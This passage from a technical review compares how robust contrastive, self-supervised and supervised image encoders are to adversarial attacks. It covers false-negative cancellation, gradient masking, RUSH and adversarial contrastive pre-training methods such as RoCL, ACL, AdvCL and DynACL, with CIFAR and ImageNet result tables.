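| CIFAR-10, self-supervised contrastive | 92.7% | 26.8% | 8.3% | 13.7% |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 74.9% | 14.3% | 11.5% | 13.6% |
| CIFAR-100, supervised contrastive | 76.3% | 12.6% | 9.2% | 11.9% |
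| CIFAR-100, self-supervised contrastive | 68.9% | 9.4% | 4.4% | 8.7% |

The self-supervised network did worst under every attack on both datasets. It also lost the largest share of its accuracy, so its lower accuracy on ordinary images doesn't explain the result. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the relative drop in accuracy was 85% for self-supervised training, 81% for cross-entropy and 75% for supervised contrastive learning.

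Supervised contrastive learning looks more robust than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 cross-entropy was ahead under every attack except one with a different kind of limit. So labels seem to help, but when they are available, the contrastive loss has no consistent advantage over cross-entropy.

Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, found the same ranking for self-supervised training. They trained for only 200 passes and attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD. Adding either cross-entropy or a supervised contrastive loss to the self-supervised loss made the network more robust.

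They also attacked the encoders without using the classifier, by changing each image to raise the pre-training loss. With changes limited to 4/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 30.3% with supervised contrastive learning and from 84.3% to 19.6% with the self-supervised version. The encoder itself is therefore vulnerable, not only the linear classifier on top of it.

### Larger models break the pattern

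For ImageNet, Gupta and colleagues used pretrained models, so the models differ in training recipe as well as loss. The table shows accuracy under attacks limited to 0.25/255, a quarter of one pixel-intensity step.

| Network | Training | Ordinary images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 76.7% | 28.2% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | 69.0% | 10.9% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 75.3% | 11.7% | 10.8% |
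| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 74.6% | 32.6% | 17.3% |
| Vision transformer | Supervised | 81.1% | 59.6% | 47.0% |
| Vision transformer | MoCo v3 | 76.7% | 39.9% | 27.9% |
| Vision transformer | DINO | 78.0% | 58.0% | 51.5% |

SimCLR and MoCo v3, which use negative pairs, were much easier to fool than the supervised networks. BYOL was slightly harder to fool than the supervised ResNet-50, and under AutoAttack DINO was harder to fool than the supervised transformer. Neither BYOL nor DINO uses negative pairs, so these exceptions fit an explanation based on false negatives. SwAV also has no negative pairs, but its clustering step spreads the images evenly across clusters, which may explain why it did badly.

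High ordinary accuracy did not protect contrastive models in video tests either. On UCF101, a set of short clips of human actions, a contrastive method called TCLR reached 75.5% accuracy and a supervised network reached 59.4%. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, TCLR fell to 4.0% and the supervised network to 12.6%.

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, reached a different conclusion on ImageNet. They compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders with a supervised one under 34 attacks. Eighteen of the attacks alter each image separately, and 16 add one fixed pattern, called a universal perturbation, to every image. Average accuracy across all 34 was 40.5% for MoCo v3, 38.9% for BYOL and 34.5% for the supervised network. DINO (34.2%) and SimCLR (32.1%) were slightly below the supervised network.

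MoCo v3 is therefore strong and DINO weak in this comparison, the reverse of what Gupta and colleagues found. Much of the conflict comes from the choice of network architecture. Gupta and colleagues tested both methods only on vision transformers, and when Çağatan and colleagues used vision transformers, DINO had a smaller average drop than MoCo v3 (42% compared with 51%).

The results also suggest that the contrastive loss matters less than the rest of the design. SimCLR and all three versions of MoCo use InfoNCE, but the average drop was 71% for the original MoCo, 52% for MoCo v2, 46% for MoCo v3 and 53% for SimCLR. MoCo v2 added a projection head and stronger augmentations. MoCo v3 added a small prediction network like BYOL's and dropped the queue of saved embeddings. Çağatan and colleagues mainly credit the projection head and the prediction network, but the ready-made models they used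 differ in several ways at once.

There are two reasons to be cautious about MoCo v3's lead. First, an average over many attacks includes weak ones, such as changing a single pixel, whereas a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. Second, none of the eight networks in this comparison kept more than 1.2% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 1/255.

The PGD attack also seems to have been poorly tuned for the smallest limit. At 0.25/255, 40 steps left SimCLR with 26.8% accuracy, while a single step of FGSM left it with 24.3%, though 40 steps should do at least as much damage as one. With the same limit and number of steps, Gupta and colleagues' PGD left a SimCLR model with almost the same ordinary accuracy at 10.9%.

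The ranking also depends on whether researchers use a linear probe or fine-tune the encoder. Çağatan and colleagues applied the ImageNet encoders to CIFAR-10 and attacked them with FGSM at the quarter-step limit. With linear probes, the supervised encoder had the smallest relative drop, 53%, compared with 58% to 79% for the self-supervised encoders. After fine-tuning, it had the largest drop, 35%, compared with 17% to 31% for the others.

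### False negatives and the gaps between classes

Gupta and colleagues attribute the weakness of self-supervised contrastive learning to training that pushes apart false negative pairs along with true ones, which spreads individual images evenly over the sphere. They argue that each class then covers a wide region with little space between it and its neighbours, so many images lie close to a boundary and a small change to the pixels can push them across it. Supervised contrastive learning instead spreads whole classes evenly, so each class can stay compact.

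One check of the claim about spacing is the ratio of the average distance between embeddings of CIFAR-10 images from different classes to the average distance between those from the same class. The ratio was 1.98 for supervised contrastive learning and 1.19 for the self-supervised version. It would be 1 if embeddings ignored class, so the self-supervised encoder kept the classes only slightly apart.

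If false negatives make self-supervised networks easier to fool, these networks should also be less vulnerable on CIFAR-100, where about one negative pair in 100 is false, than on CIFAR-10, where about one in ten is. The evidence is mixed. Under AutoAttack, the difference in relative drop between the self-supervised and supervised contrastive networks shrinks from about 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10 to 3 on CIFAR-100, but the difference between the self-supervised and cross-entropy networks stays at about 5 points. SimCLR also did very badly on ImageNet, where false negatives are much rarer than on either CIFAR dataset.

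The link from class spacing to robustness is the weakest. Su and colleagues' attacks succeeded even on networks with very compact, widely separated classes. The supervised contrastive network, which had a ratio of 1.98, still lost three quarters of its accuracy under attacks limited to 1/255. Çağatan and colleagues also measured distances within and between classes on CIFAR-10 and found no meaningful correlation with robustness across their encoders.

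### Removing the false negatives

Removing the suspected cause is a better test of the explanation. Gupta and colleagues did this with a method they call adaptive false negative cancellation. During training, it compares the anchor's embedding with those of its supposed negatives. If the similarity is above a threshold, the two images probably show the same kind of thing, so the method stops treating them as a negative pair. Embeddings are unreliable early in training, so the threshold starts at 0.99 and falls gradually to 0.7.

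This method was compared with two earlier ones, FNC and IFND, which were designed to improve ordinary accuracy. FNC uses a fixed threshold and discards a set number of the most similar negatives. IFND clusters the images and uses the clusters as provisional labels. All the results are for CIFAR-10.

| Training | Ordinary images | FGSM, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
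| SimCLR | 92.7% | 13.4% | 13.7% | 4.3% |
| SimCLR with FNC | 94.9% | 16.3% | 14.7% | 6.6% |
| SimCLR with IFND | 95.1% | 18.8% | 15.1% | 7.1% |
| SimCLR with the adaptive method | 93.5% | 24.9% | 19.3% | 8.7% |
| Supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 31.8% | 24.3% | 11.5% |

The main claim in the paper is that the adaptive method closed up to 68% of the robustness gap between self-supervised and supervised contrastive learning. The 68% comes from FGSM at 16/255, where the relative drop was 86% for SimCLR, 73% for the adaptive method and 67% for supervised contrastive learning. The adaptive method thus removed 13 of the 19 percentage points between SimCLR and supervised contrastive learning. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, a harder test, it closed 58% of the gap.

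This is good evidence that false negative pairs cause part of the weakness, because the method changes little else about training. Better ordinary accuracy cannot explain the gain, since FNC and IFND raised ordinary accuracy more than this method did and robustness less. However, the method narrows a gap between two fragile models. Even supervised contrastive learning, which has no false negatives, keeps only 11.5% accuracy under perturbations of 2/255.

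### Enforcing a margin

If narrow gaps between classes were the main problem, a loss that demands wider ones should help. Wang, Nayyem and Rakin (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Through Supervised Contrastive Learning*, tried this on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. They combined cross-entropy with a margin loss, which for one positive and one negative pair is

max(0, 0.5 − s⁺) + max(0, s⁻ − 0.1)

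Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the cosine similarities of the positive and negative pairs. A positive pair adds to the loss only if its similarity is below 0.5, and a negative pair only if its similarity is above 0.1. If the positive pair's similarity is 0.3 and the negative pair's is 0.4, the loss is (0.5 − 0.3) + (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.5.

The experiments used only the FGSM attack. The margin loss raised accuracy under attack from 12.0% to 12.6% at a perturbation limit of 0.02 on the paper's pixel scale. An ordinary supervised contrastive loss, added to cross-entropy without augmentations, raised it from 19.7% to 20.4% at 0.01. When the contrastive loss was added after cross-entropy training, accuracy at 0.01 fell from 20.2% to 19.8%.

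Wang and colleagues conclude that both losses improve robustness, but the gains are too small to support this. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, so an accuracy near 20% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, and a difference of 0.7 points could easily be chance. A single-step attack also misses many harmful changes. In Gupta and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, networks kept 27% to 39% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, but the supervised and self-supervised networks fell to 0% under PGD at the same limit.

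### What an attack does inside the network

Ghofrani and colleagues compared each network layer's output on ordinary images with its output on attacked versions, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two sets of representations are. In networks trained only on ordinary images, the two differed greatly, especially in the last layers, whether the training was cross-entropy, supervised contrastive or self-supervised contrastive.

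This result limits the invariance argument for contrastive learning. A contrastive encoder learns to give similar embeddings to two crops of a photograph, but it gives very different embeddings to a photograph and an attacked copy that looks the same to a person. Adversarial training removed most of this difference under all three losses, and it also made the representations of networks trained with different losses more similar.

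Ghofrani and colleagues suggest that networks would be more robust if their last layers gave similar outputs for clean and attacked images. But the correlation they found between similarity and robustness is partly to be expected. An attack has to change the final layers' output to change the classifier's answer, so any network that resists the attack will tend to have similar outputs there.

### Can uniformity help with corruption and hurt under attack?

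Gupta and colleagues attribute encoders' greater vulnerability to attack to an even spread of image representations. But *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* reports that rewarding an even spread made a supervised network more accurate on corrupted images.

An encoder can be more robust to corruption than another and still be easier to attack, because corruption and attacks test different things. Suppose a compact encoder places an image 0.5 from the nearest boundary, and fog moves the embedding 0.25 towards it. A more spread-out encoder places the same image 0.3 from the boundary, but it uses more features of the image, so fog moves the embedding by 0.1. Fog would have to move the embedding twice as far to fool the compact encoder and three times as far to fool the spread-out one. But an attacker who could move either embedding by 0.4 would fool only the spread-out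 encoder.

*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) similarly summarises earlier work as showing that self-supervised encoders are more robust to corruptions, but that DINO's training provides no extra security against adversarial examples.

The evidence on corruption is more mixed. Gupta and colleagues also tested their ResNet-50 models on ImageNet-C's mildest corruptions. On average, SimCLR's drop in accuracy was 33% larger than the supervised network's and SwAV's was 12% larger, while BYOL did about as well as the supervised network. SimCLR held up well on only a few corruptions, such as changes in brightness and contrast, which resemble the augmentations used to train it.

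The results may differ because of how the classifiers were trained. Gupta and colleagues tested classifiers trained on clean images. In most of the comparisons that favoured contrastive encoders, the labelled images had the same alteration as the test images, so the classifier could adjust to it. An encoder that spreads its outputs evenly may keep more information about a corrupted image, but a fixed classifier may not be able to use it. Shi and colleagues found this for shifted data. The direct test would be to attack networks that differ only in how strongly their training rewarded uniformity.

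### How a weak defence can look strong

An attack such as PGD uses the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the loss, to find changes that fool the model. A defence can make the gradient useless while leaving the model vulnerable to such changes. The attack then fails and the defence looks robust, a problem known as gradient masking.

Suppose, for example, that a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But a slightly larger change can push many pixels to the next level and fool the classifier. The attacker can avoid this problem by keeping the rounding when computing the classifier's answer but ignoring it when computing the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*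 (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a general version of this method.

Randomness can mislead an attack too. If a defence adds fresh noise to the image each time, the gradient changes each time as well, and successive steps of the attack partly cancel. The attacker's answer is to average the gradient over many draws of the noise:

average gradient = (1/n) Σ ∇ loss(x + δᵢ)

Here x is the image, δᵢ is one draw of the noise, n is the number of draws and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The error in the average shrinks as 1/√n. Suppose the true gradient for a pixel is 1, and the noise adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation 10. A single draw then has the wrong sign 46% of the time, which is barely better than chance. Averaging 64 draws reduces this to 21%, and averaging 1,000 to less than 0.1%.

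Gradient masking is common. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of these completely and one partly. They also list warning signs:

- a one-step attack does more damage than one with many steps
- an attack without access to the model's gradients does more damage than one with access
- some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit
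- random search finds harmful changes that a gradient-based attack misses
- a larger limit does not help the attacker

A defence can show none of the five signs of gradient masking and still depend on it. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about defences that inject random noise, whose apparent robustness often comes from obscuring the gradients that attacks use.

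A convincing test therefore needs an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, say that researchers should assume the attacker knows everything about how the defence works except values such as fresh random noise. The attack should cover the whole defence, including any processing of the image before classification. It also needs a loss that rises as the classifier gets closer to an error, and enough steps to reach a high value of that loss. If gradients remain unhelpful, the attacker should try methods that use only the classifier's outputs.

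Even researchers who try to test their defences with adaptive attacks often fail to do it well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied 13 published defences, almost all of which their inventors had tested this way, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Their attacks were usually simpler than the original ones, but no single strategy worked against all the defences, so they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

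### Contrastive learning with random noise

Pang, Liu and Zhou (2022) make the strongest claim for contrastive learning without adversarial training. In *RUSH*, they argue that pulling similar images together makes an encoder less sensitive to small changes, which gives it a "natural robustness". Like other forms of the invariance argument, theirs concerns random changes rather than the worst-case change an attacker would look for.

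RUSH combines SimCLR with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. It adds noise to one of the two views in pre-training and to the images used to fit the classifier. At test time, it classifies 64 noisy copies of each image. The noise changes each pixel value by up to 30% of the full range, almost ten times the attacker's limit of 8/255.

On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues report 87.9% accuracy on ordinary images, 77.8% under PGD at 8/255 and 79.5% under AutoAttack. The best adversarially trained model in their comparison, which is much larger, scored 66.5% under AutoAttack. They ran PGD for 20 steps with the gradient averaged over 64 draws, and used the standard version of AutoAttack with noise added in the same way, so they adapted the attacks at least partly to the defence.

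Their own comparisons show that contrastive pre-training is not enough by itself.

| Pre-training | Where they added noise | Ordinary images | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Nowhere | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| SimCLR | Fitting the classifier and testing | 87.2% | 67.8% |
| SimCLR | Pre-training, fitting and testing | 87.8% | 77.5% |
| Supervised | Nowhere | 87.6% | 0.1% |
| Supervised | Fitting the classifier and testing | 65.4% | 37.6% |
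| Supervised | Pre-training, fitting and testing | 63.6% | 51.0% |

Several results suggest that the attacks were too weak. AutoAttack includes two forms of PGD and should reduce accuracy more than 20 steps of PGD, but it reduced it less. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 80 increased accuracy from 77.5% to 78.3%. At a limit of 32/255, four times the usual one, the model still classified 56.7% of the images correctly after 80 steps. With noise of up to 70% of the pixel range, accuracy was 85.0% under attack, almost the same as the 85.5% on ordinary images.

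The most damaging evidence against RUSH comes from a test that Pang and colleagues present as a strength. They tested RUSH on images altered to fool other models. Images made with PGD to fool ACL, an adversarially trained contrastive model, reduced RUSH's accuracy to 62.3%, while images made to fool RUSH reduced it only to 79.9%. An attack designed for another model should not work better than one designed for RUSH. The results also contradict Pang and colleagues' statement that every method did worst against attacks on itself.

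This is one of the warning signs on Athalye and colleagues' list. It also means that RUSH's robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most about 62%, not 78%, because robust accuracy cannot be higher than the accuracy under any permitted attack. A stronger attack might lower it much further. Randomized smoothing can provide a mathematical guarantee against attacks within an ℓ2 limit, but RUSH's figures were measured by running attacks, so they carry no such guarantee.

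Contrastive pre-training may help an encoder cope with heavy random noise better than supervised pre-training does, which would make it a better starting point for smoothing. When Pang and colleagues added noise only while fitting the classifier and testing, the SimCLR encoder kept 87.2% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 65.4% for the supervised encoder.

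## Does contrastive learning on adversarial examples produce robust classifiers?

Contrastive learning on adversarial examples produces classifiers that withstand strong attacks, and the best roughly match supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Of four methods published between 2020 and 2023, the strongest kept 46.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 46.2% for a well-tuned supervised network. This robustness comes from the adversarial examples. Çağatan and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test eight encoders trained only on ordinary images, and none kept more than 0.03% accuracy under one version of PGD. The contrastive approach requires a lot of computation, however, and is useful mainly when labels are scarce.

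### Attacking an image without its label

Supervised adversarial training alternates between two steps. An attack alters each training image to raise the cross-entropy loss, and an update then changes the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The attack needs a label, because cross-entropy does. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used the contrastive loss instead, which needs only a second view of the same image. Their method, RoCL, repeats three steps for each batch:

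1. Make two randomly augmented views of every image, t(x) and t′(x).
2. Use PGD to alter t(x), by at most 8/255 per pixel value, in whatever way most raises its contrastive loss.
3. Update the encoder to bring the embeddings of t(x), t′(x) and the altered view together, and to push other images away.

The objective behind these steps is

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( t(x) + δ, t′(x), negatives; θ ) ]

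θ stands for the weights of the encoder and its projection head, δ is the change to the image, ε is the limit on the size of that change, L is the contrastive loss, and E is an average over images and augmentations. The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the weights.

In the worked example from the first section, the positive pair had similarity 0.8, the negatives had 0.2 and 0, and the loss was 0.41. If an attack on the anchor lowers the positive similarity to 0.3 and raises the first negative's to 0.6, the loss rises to 1.2. The encoder now resembles a classifier that has mistaken one image for another. The training update adjusts the weights so that the same change to the pixels moves the embedding less.

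The attack's objective matters a great deal. RoCL reached 40.3% accuracy under PGD with an attack that maximised the contrastive loss and 40.1% with one that maximised the squared distance between embeddings, but 9.3% with one that only lowered the cosine similarity between the two views.

RoCL's 40.3% accuracy comes from a linear probe on a ResNet-18, under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. In the same test, SimCLR scored 0.6% and supervised adversarial training scored 44.5%. Raising the number of steps to 100 lowered RoCL's accuracy by only half a percentage point, but its accuracy was 26% to 28% in later tests with AutoAttack.

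Kim and colleagues also report that RoCL beats supervised adversarial training on types of attack that neither was trained on. At an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, for instance, RoCL scored 63.8% and the supervised network 59.3%. This evidence is weak because doubling the limit from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered the supervised network's score by 13 points but RoCL's by less than 3. A larger limit that barely helps the attacker is a common sign of a poor attack.

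### Separate normalization for clean and attacked images

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, worked out how best to mix ordinary and attacked views. Their method, ACL, has three versions. One attacks both views of each image, and another attacks only one. The "dual stream" version adds the contrastive loss for a pair of ordinary views to the contrastive loss for the same pair after both are attacked.

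Mixing ordinary and attacked images causes a problem in batch normalization, a standard part of image networks that rescales each layer's outputs using their mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. The two kinds of image produce different means and spreads, so a single set of normalization parameters suits neither. ACL therefore keeps a separate set for each kind and shares all the other weights.

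Jiang and colleagues compared the versions by using each encoder as the starting point for supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

| Starting point | Ordinary images | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 79.9% | 49.4% |
| SimCLR | 81.6% | 50.0% |
| ACL, both views attacked | 78.7% | 50.1% |
| ACL, one view attacked | 80.8% | 52.1% |
| ACL, dual stream | 82.2% | 52.8% |
| ACL, dual stream, shared normalization | 73.2% | 40.1% |

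Sharing the normalization made ACL worse than no pre-training. In a separate test, a linear probe on ACL's frozen encoder scored 91.0% on ordinary images and 0.2% under attack when the encoder used the normalization for ordinary images. With the normalization for attacked images, it scored 79.8% and 30.3%. The convolutional weights were identical in both cases, so someone who deployed this encoder with the wrong normalization would lose nearly all of its robustness.

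RoCL and ACL both inherit false negative pairs from SimCLR, so either could use the false negative cancellation described in the previous section.

### Attacking the whole image

RoCL and ACL train on attacked crops, some of which show only a small part of the image, whereas an attacker alters the whole image. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvCL to try to correct this mismatch. AdvCL compares four views of each image: two ordinary augmented views, an attacked copy of the uncropped original, and a copy with only the high-frequency content, meaning edges and fine texture. It includes the high-frequency copy because attacks tend to concentrate on fine detail.

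AdvCL also addresses a mismatch between contrastive training, which teaches an encoder to tell individual images apart, and the final task of distinguishing classes. Fan and colleagues used another network, trained with SimCLR on ImageNet, to sort the CIFAR images into clusters, and treated the cluster numbers as provisional labels, or pseudo-labels. AdvCL then trains on the contrastive loss together with a cross-entropy loss for predicting an attacked image's cluster.

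Most of the benefit came from attacking the uncropped image. Accuracy under PGD was 42% to 44% when the attack targeted augmented views and 50.2% when it targeted the original image. The high-frequency view added 0.3 points, which is too little to count as a finding. Removing the pseudo-labels lowered accuracy from 50.5% to 48.9% under attack and from 80.9% to 77.7% on ordinary images.

### Weakening the augmentations during training

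Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, attributed the remaining gap to the augmentations. Contrastive learning needs strong augmentations because weak ones give it little to learn from. But strong augmentations make the training images unlike the test images, so robustness learned in training transfers poorly to the test images. By one statistical measure, the distance between training and test images is six times as large with SimCLR's augmentations as with those used in supervised adversarial training.

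Strong augmentations can also make robustness impossible to learn. If two images from different classes differ by at most 16/255 in every pixel value, the image halfway between them is within 8/255 of both, so no classifier can be right about every image within 8/255 of each. With the mild augmentations used in supervised training, CIFAR-10 images from different classes always differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel value. With strong augmentations, the smallest distance between classes is close to zero, probably because some photographs contain plain black or white areas and a tight crop can show nothing else.

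Using half-strength augmentations throughout raised ACL's accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.6% to 41.8%. Luo and colleagues did better with a method called DynACL, which starts with strong augmentations and weakens them as training goes on:

s(t) = 1 − ⌊t/K⌋ · K/T

Here s is the strength, t is the number of passes through the data so far, T is the total number of passes, K is the number of passes between changes in strength, and the brackets mean rounding down. With T at 1,000 and K at 50, the strength falls from 1 to 0.05 in steps of 0.05. At full strength a crop may keep as little as 10% of an image, and at zero strength only a random flip remains. The weights on the two halves of ACL's loss also change, starting equal and ending at about 0.37 for ordinary views and 1.63 for attacked ones.

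A second version, DynACL++, adds a short final training stage with pseudo-labels. It gets these labels by clustering its own embeddings, so unlike AdvCL, it needs no outside network. The schedule alone raised ACL's accuracy under AutoAttack by 7.4 points, the final stage alone raised it by 5.6, and the two together raised it by 8.8.

### How the methods compare

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for a ResNet-18 with an ordinary linear probe. Two of the papers report their own tests of the earlier methods, with somewhat different results.

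| Pre-training | Ordinary images, Luo and colleagues | AutoAttack, Luo and colleagues | Ordinary images, Fan and colleagues | AutoAttack, Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 84.4% | 46.2% | 79.8% | 42.2% |
| RoCL | 77.9% | 26.1% | 79.9% | 28.4% |
| ACL | 79.3% | 37.6% | 77.9% | 39.1% |
| AdvCL | 80.9% | 42.6% | 80.9% | 42.6% |
| AdvCL without the ImageNet network | 73.2% | 37.5% | – | – |
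| DynACL | 77.4% | 45.0% | – | – |
| DynACL++ | 79.8% | 46.5% | – | – |

The conclusion about AdvCL depends on which supervised baseline it is compared with. AdvCL matches Fan and colleagues' supervised network but clearly trails the better-tuned one that Luo and colleagues used, which scores four points higher.

Luo and colleagues present DynACL++ as the first self-supervised method to outperform supervised adversarial training. But its lead under attack is 0.2 points, which is less than the standard error of about 0.5 points for an accuracy near 46% on 10,000 test images. It would be fairer to call the two methods comparable under attack, with DynACL++ 4.5 points less accurate on ordinary images. On CIFAR-100, the supervised network was more accurate both under AutoAttack (23.3% against 20.1%) and on ordinary images (59.0% against 52.3%).

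The results also depend on the choice of attack. Under PGD, Fan and colleagues' AdvCL led their supervised network by six points, 50.5% to 44.4%, but under AutoAttack it led by only 0.4 points. RoCL scored 11 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while the supervised network scored only two points lower. PGD seems to overestimate the robustness of contrastive encoders in particular, so a contrastive method's lead under PGD alone may not mean it is more robust.

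AdvCL's dependence on outside data is also easy to miss in PGD tests. In Fan and colleagues' PGD tests, replacing the ImageNet-trained network that supplied the clusters with one trained on CIFAR-10 made almost no difference. When Luo and colleagues made a similar substitution, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by five points.

### Losing robustness on the way to a classifier

A robust encoder does not guarantee a robust classifier. No attack smaller than m/K can succeed, where m is the embedding's distance from the decision boundary and a change to the input moves the embedding by at most K times the size of that change. Adversarial pre-training reduces K in the directions that matter for telling images apart. Each way of adding a classifier then affects m and K differently.

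An ordinary linear probe leaves K unchanged, but it is trained on clean images, so its training doesn't penalize relying on the parts of the embedding that an attack can still change. Training the linear classifier on attacked images corrects for this without changing the encoder.

Ordinary fine-tuning trains all the weights on clean images, and nothing in the loss keeps K small. Fan and colleagues rule it out because they say it cannot preserve robustness, but they give no figures. Adversarial fine-tuning also trains all the weights, but on attacked, labelled images, so it amounts to supervised adversarial training with a better starting point. Researchers have also applied it to CLIP.

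Luo and colleagues report these accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with AdvCL trained without the ImageNet network:

| Pre-training | Ordinary linear probe | Linear probe on attacked images | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.2% | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| RoCL | 26.1% | 29.7% | 45.0% |
| ACL | 37.6% | 40.9% | 49.5% |
| AdvCL | 37.5% | 37.3% | 48.6% |
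| DynACL | 45.0% | 45.7% | 50.5% |
| DynACL++ | 46.5% | 48.0% | 50.3% |

With an ordinary probe, the best and worst methods are 20 points apart. After adversarial fine-tuning, the gap is less than six points, or less than two if RoCL is excluded. Most of the robustness in the last column must therefore come from the labelled adversarial training at the end. Contrastive pre-training adds only a little. DynACL finished 1.6 points ahead of the supervised starting point. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, ACL improved on random weights by 3.5 points for a ResNet-18 and 1.3 points for a larger network, both under PGD.

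Pre-training does make the final stage much faster. A network pre-trained with ACL reached 47.4% robust accuracy on validation images after one pass through the data, while one starting from random weights needed 74 more passes.

### Cost, and the case of few labels

The methods in these CIFAR-10 comparisons all use the same training images, except for AdvCL with its ImageNet network, but they differ in how much computing they need. Contrastive pre-training typically takes 1,000 passes through the data, and versions such as ACL attack two views of each image. Luo and colleagues' supervised network performed best after about 100 passes. On one graphics card, ACL took 32.7 hours, DynACL 29.4, DynACL++ 30.3 and AdvCL 105. They timed only the contrastive methods, but the supervised network must have taken far less time.

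The supervised network would not benefit from the same computing budget, because it overfits. With much longer training, its robust accuracy on test images fell by 12%, while DynACL's was still rising after 2,000 passes. So DynACL can use extra computing that plain supervised adversarial training can't, but on CIFAR-10 it needs that computing only to match supervised training.

The results differ when labels are scarce. Jiang and colleagues gave networks labels for only 1% of CIFAR-10's training images (500 labels) and left the rest unlabelled. They pre-trained a network with ACL, trained it briefly on the labelled images, used it to guess labels for the others, and then ran adversarial training on all the images. They compared this with UAT++, a leading adversarial training method for partly labelled data, and with the same procedure using Selfie instead of ACL for pre-training. In Selfie,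 the network learns to pick the right patch to fill a gap in an image.

| Method | Ordinary images, 10% of labels | PGD, 10% of labels | Ordinary images, 1% of labels | PGD, 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAT++ | 70.8% | 50.4% | 41.9% | 30.5% |
| Selfie pre-training | 72.2% | 50.4% | 53.5% | 37.8% |
| ACL pre-training | 76.7% | 51.1% | 75.7% | 50.7% |

With 10% of the labels, the methods were about equally robust. With 1%, ACL was 20 points ahead of UAT++, because 86.7% of its guessed labels were right, compared with 37.7% of UAT++'s. The advantage held under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. With 1% of the labels, Luo and colleagues measured an accuracy of 45.7% for ACL and 47.0% for DynACL++, about the same as for their supervised network with all the labels. On ordinary images, DynACL++ was less accurate than the supervised network, at 76.8% compared with 84.4%.

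STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training images and 100,000 unlabelled ones, fits the same pattern. Under AutoAttack, DynACL++ scored 47.2% and supervised adversarial training scored 29.2%. Contrastive pre-training brings a smaller gain when the encoder is moved to a new dataset. When Fan and colleagues pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear probe on STL-10, AdvCL scored 25.7% under AutoAttack and the supervised encoder scored 22.3%.

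More recent work tries to protect encoders that someone else has already trained, which avoids the computation that adversarial pre-training requires. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) proposes a robust pre-processor that cleans images before they reach the model, without tuning the model. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) introduces a defence called ZePAD, which raised average robust accuracy for several encoders by 21 to 58 points from baselines of 14% to 22%. The attacker in that test had only partial access to the model, so these gains are weak evidence of how ZePAD would perform under AutoAttack.

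### What the theory guarantees

It is not obvious that resisting an attack on the contrastive loss should help against an attack on a classifier. Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, proved that it does, under certain assumptions. With one negative per anchor, their bound has the form

classification loss under attack ≤ (contrastive loss under attack − q·ℓ(0))/(1 − q) + sampling error

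The left side is an average over all two-class tasks, using a linear classifier on the frozen encoder. As in Alvandi and Rezaei's bound, q is the probability that two randomly drawn classes are the same. The term ℓ(0) is the loss when the positive and the negative are equally similar to the anchor.

Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the loss is the hinge loss. Then q is 0.1 and ℓ(0) is 1. If the contrastive loss under attack is 0.4, the bound is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33, plus the sampling error. Every misclassified image has a hinge loss of at least 1, so, ignoring sampling error, an attacker could fool the classifier on at most a third of images. If the encoder collapses, the contrastive loss and the bound are both 1, which doesn't rule out an attacker fooling the classifier on every image.

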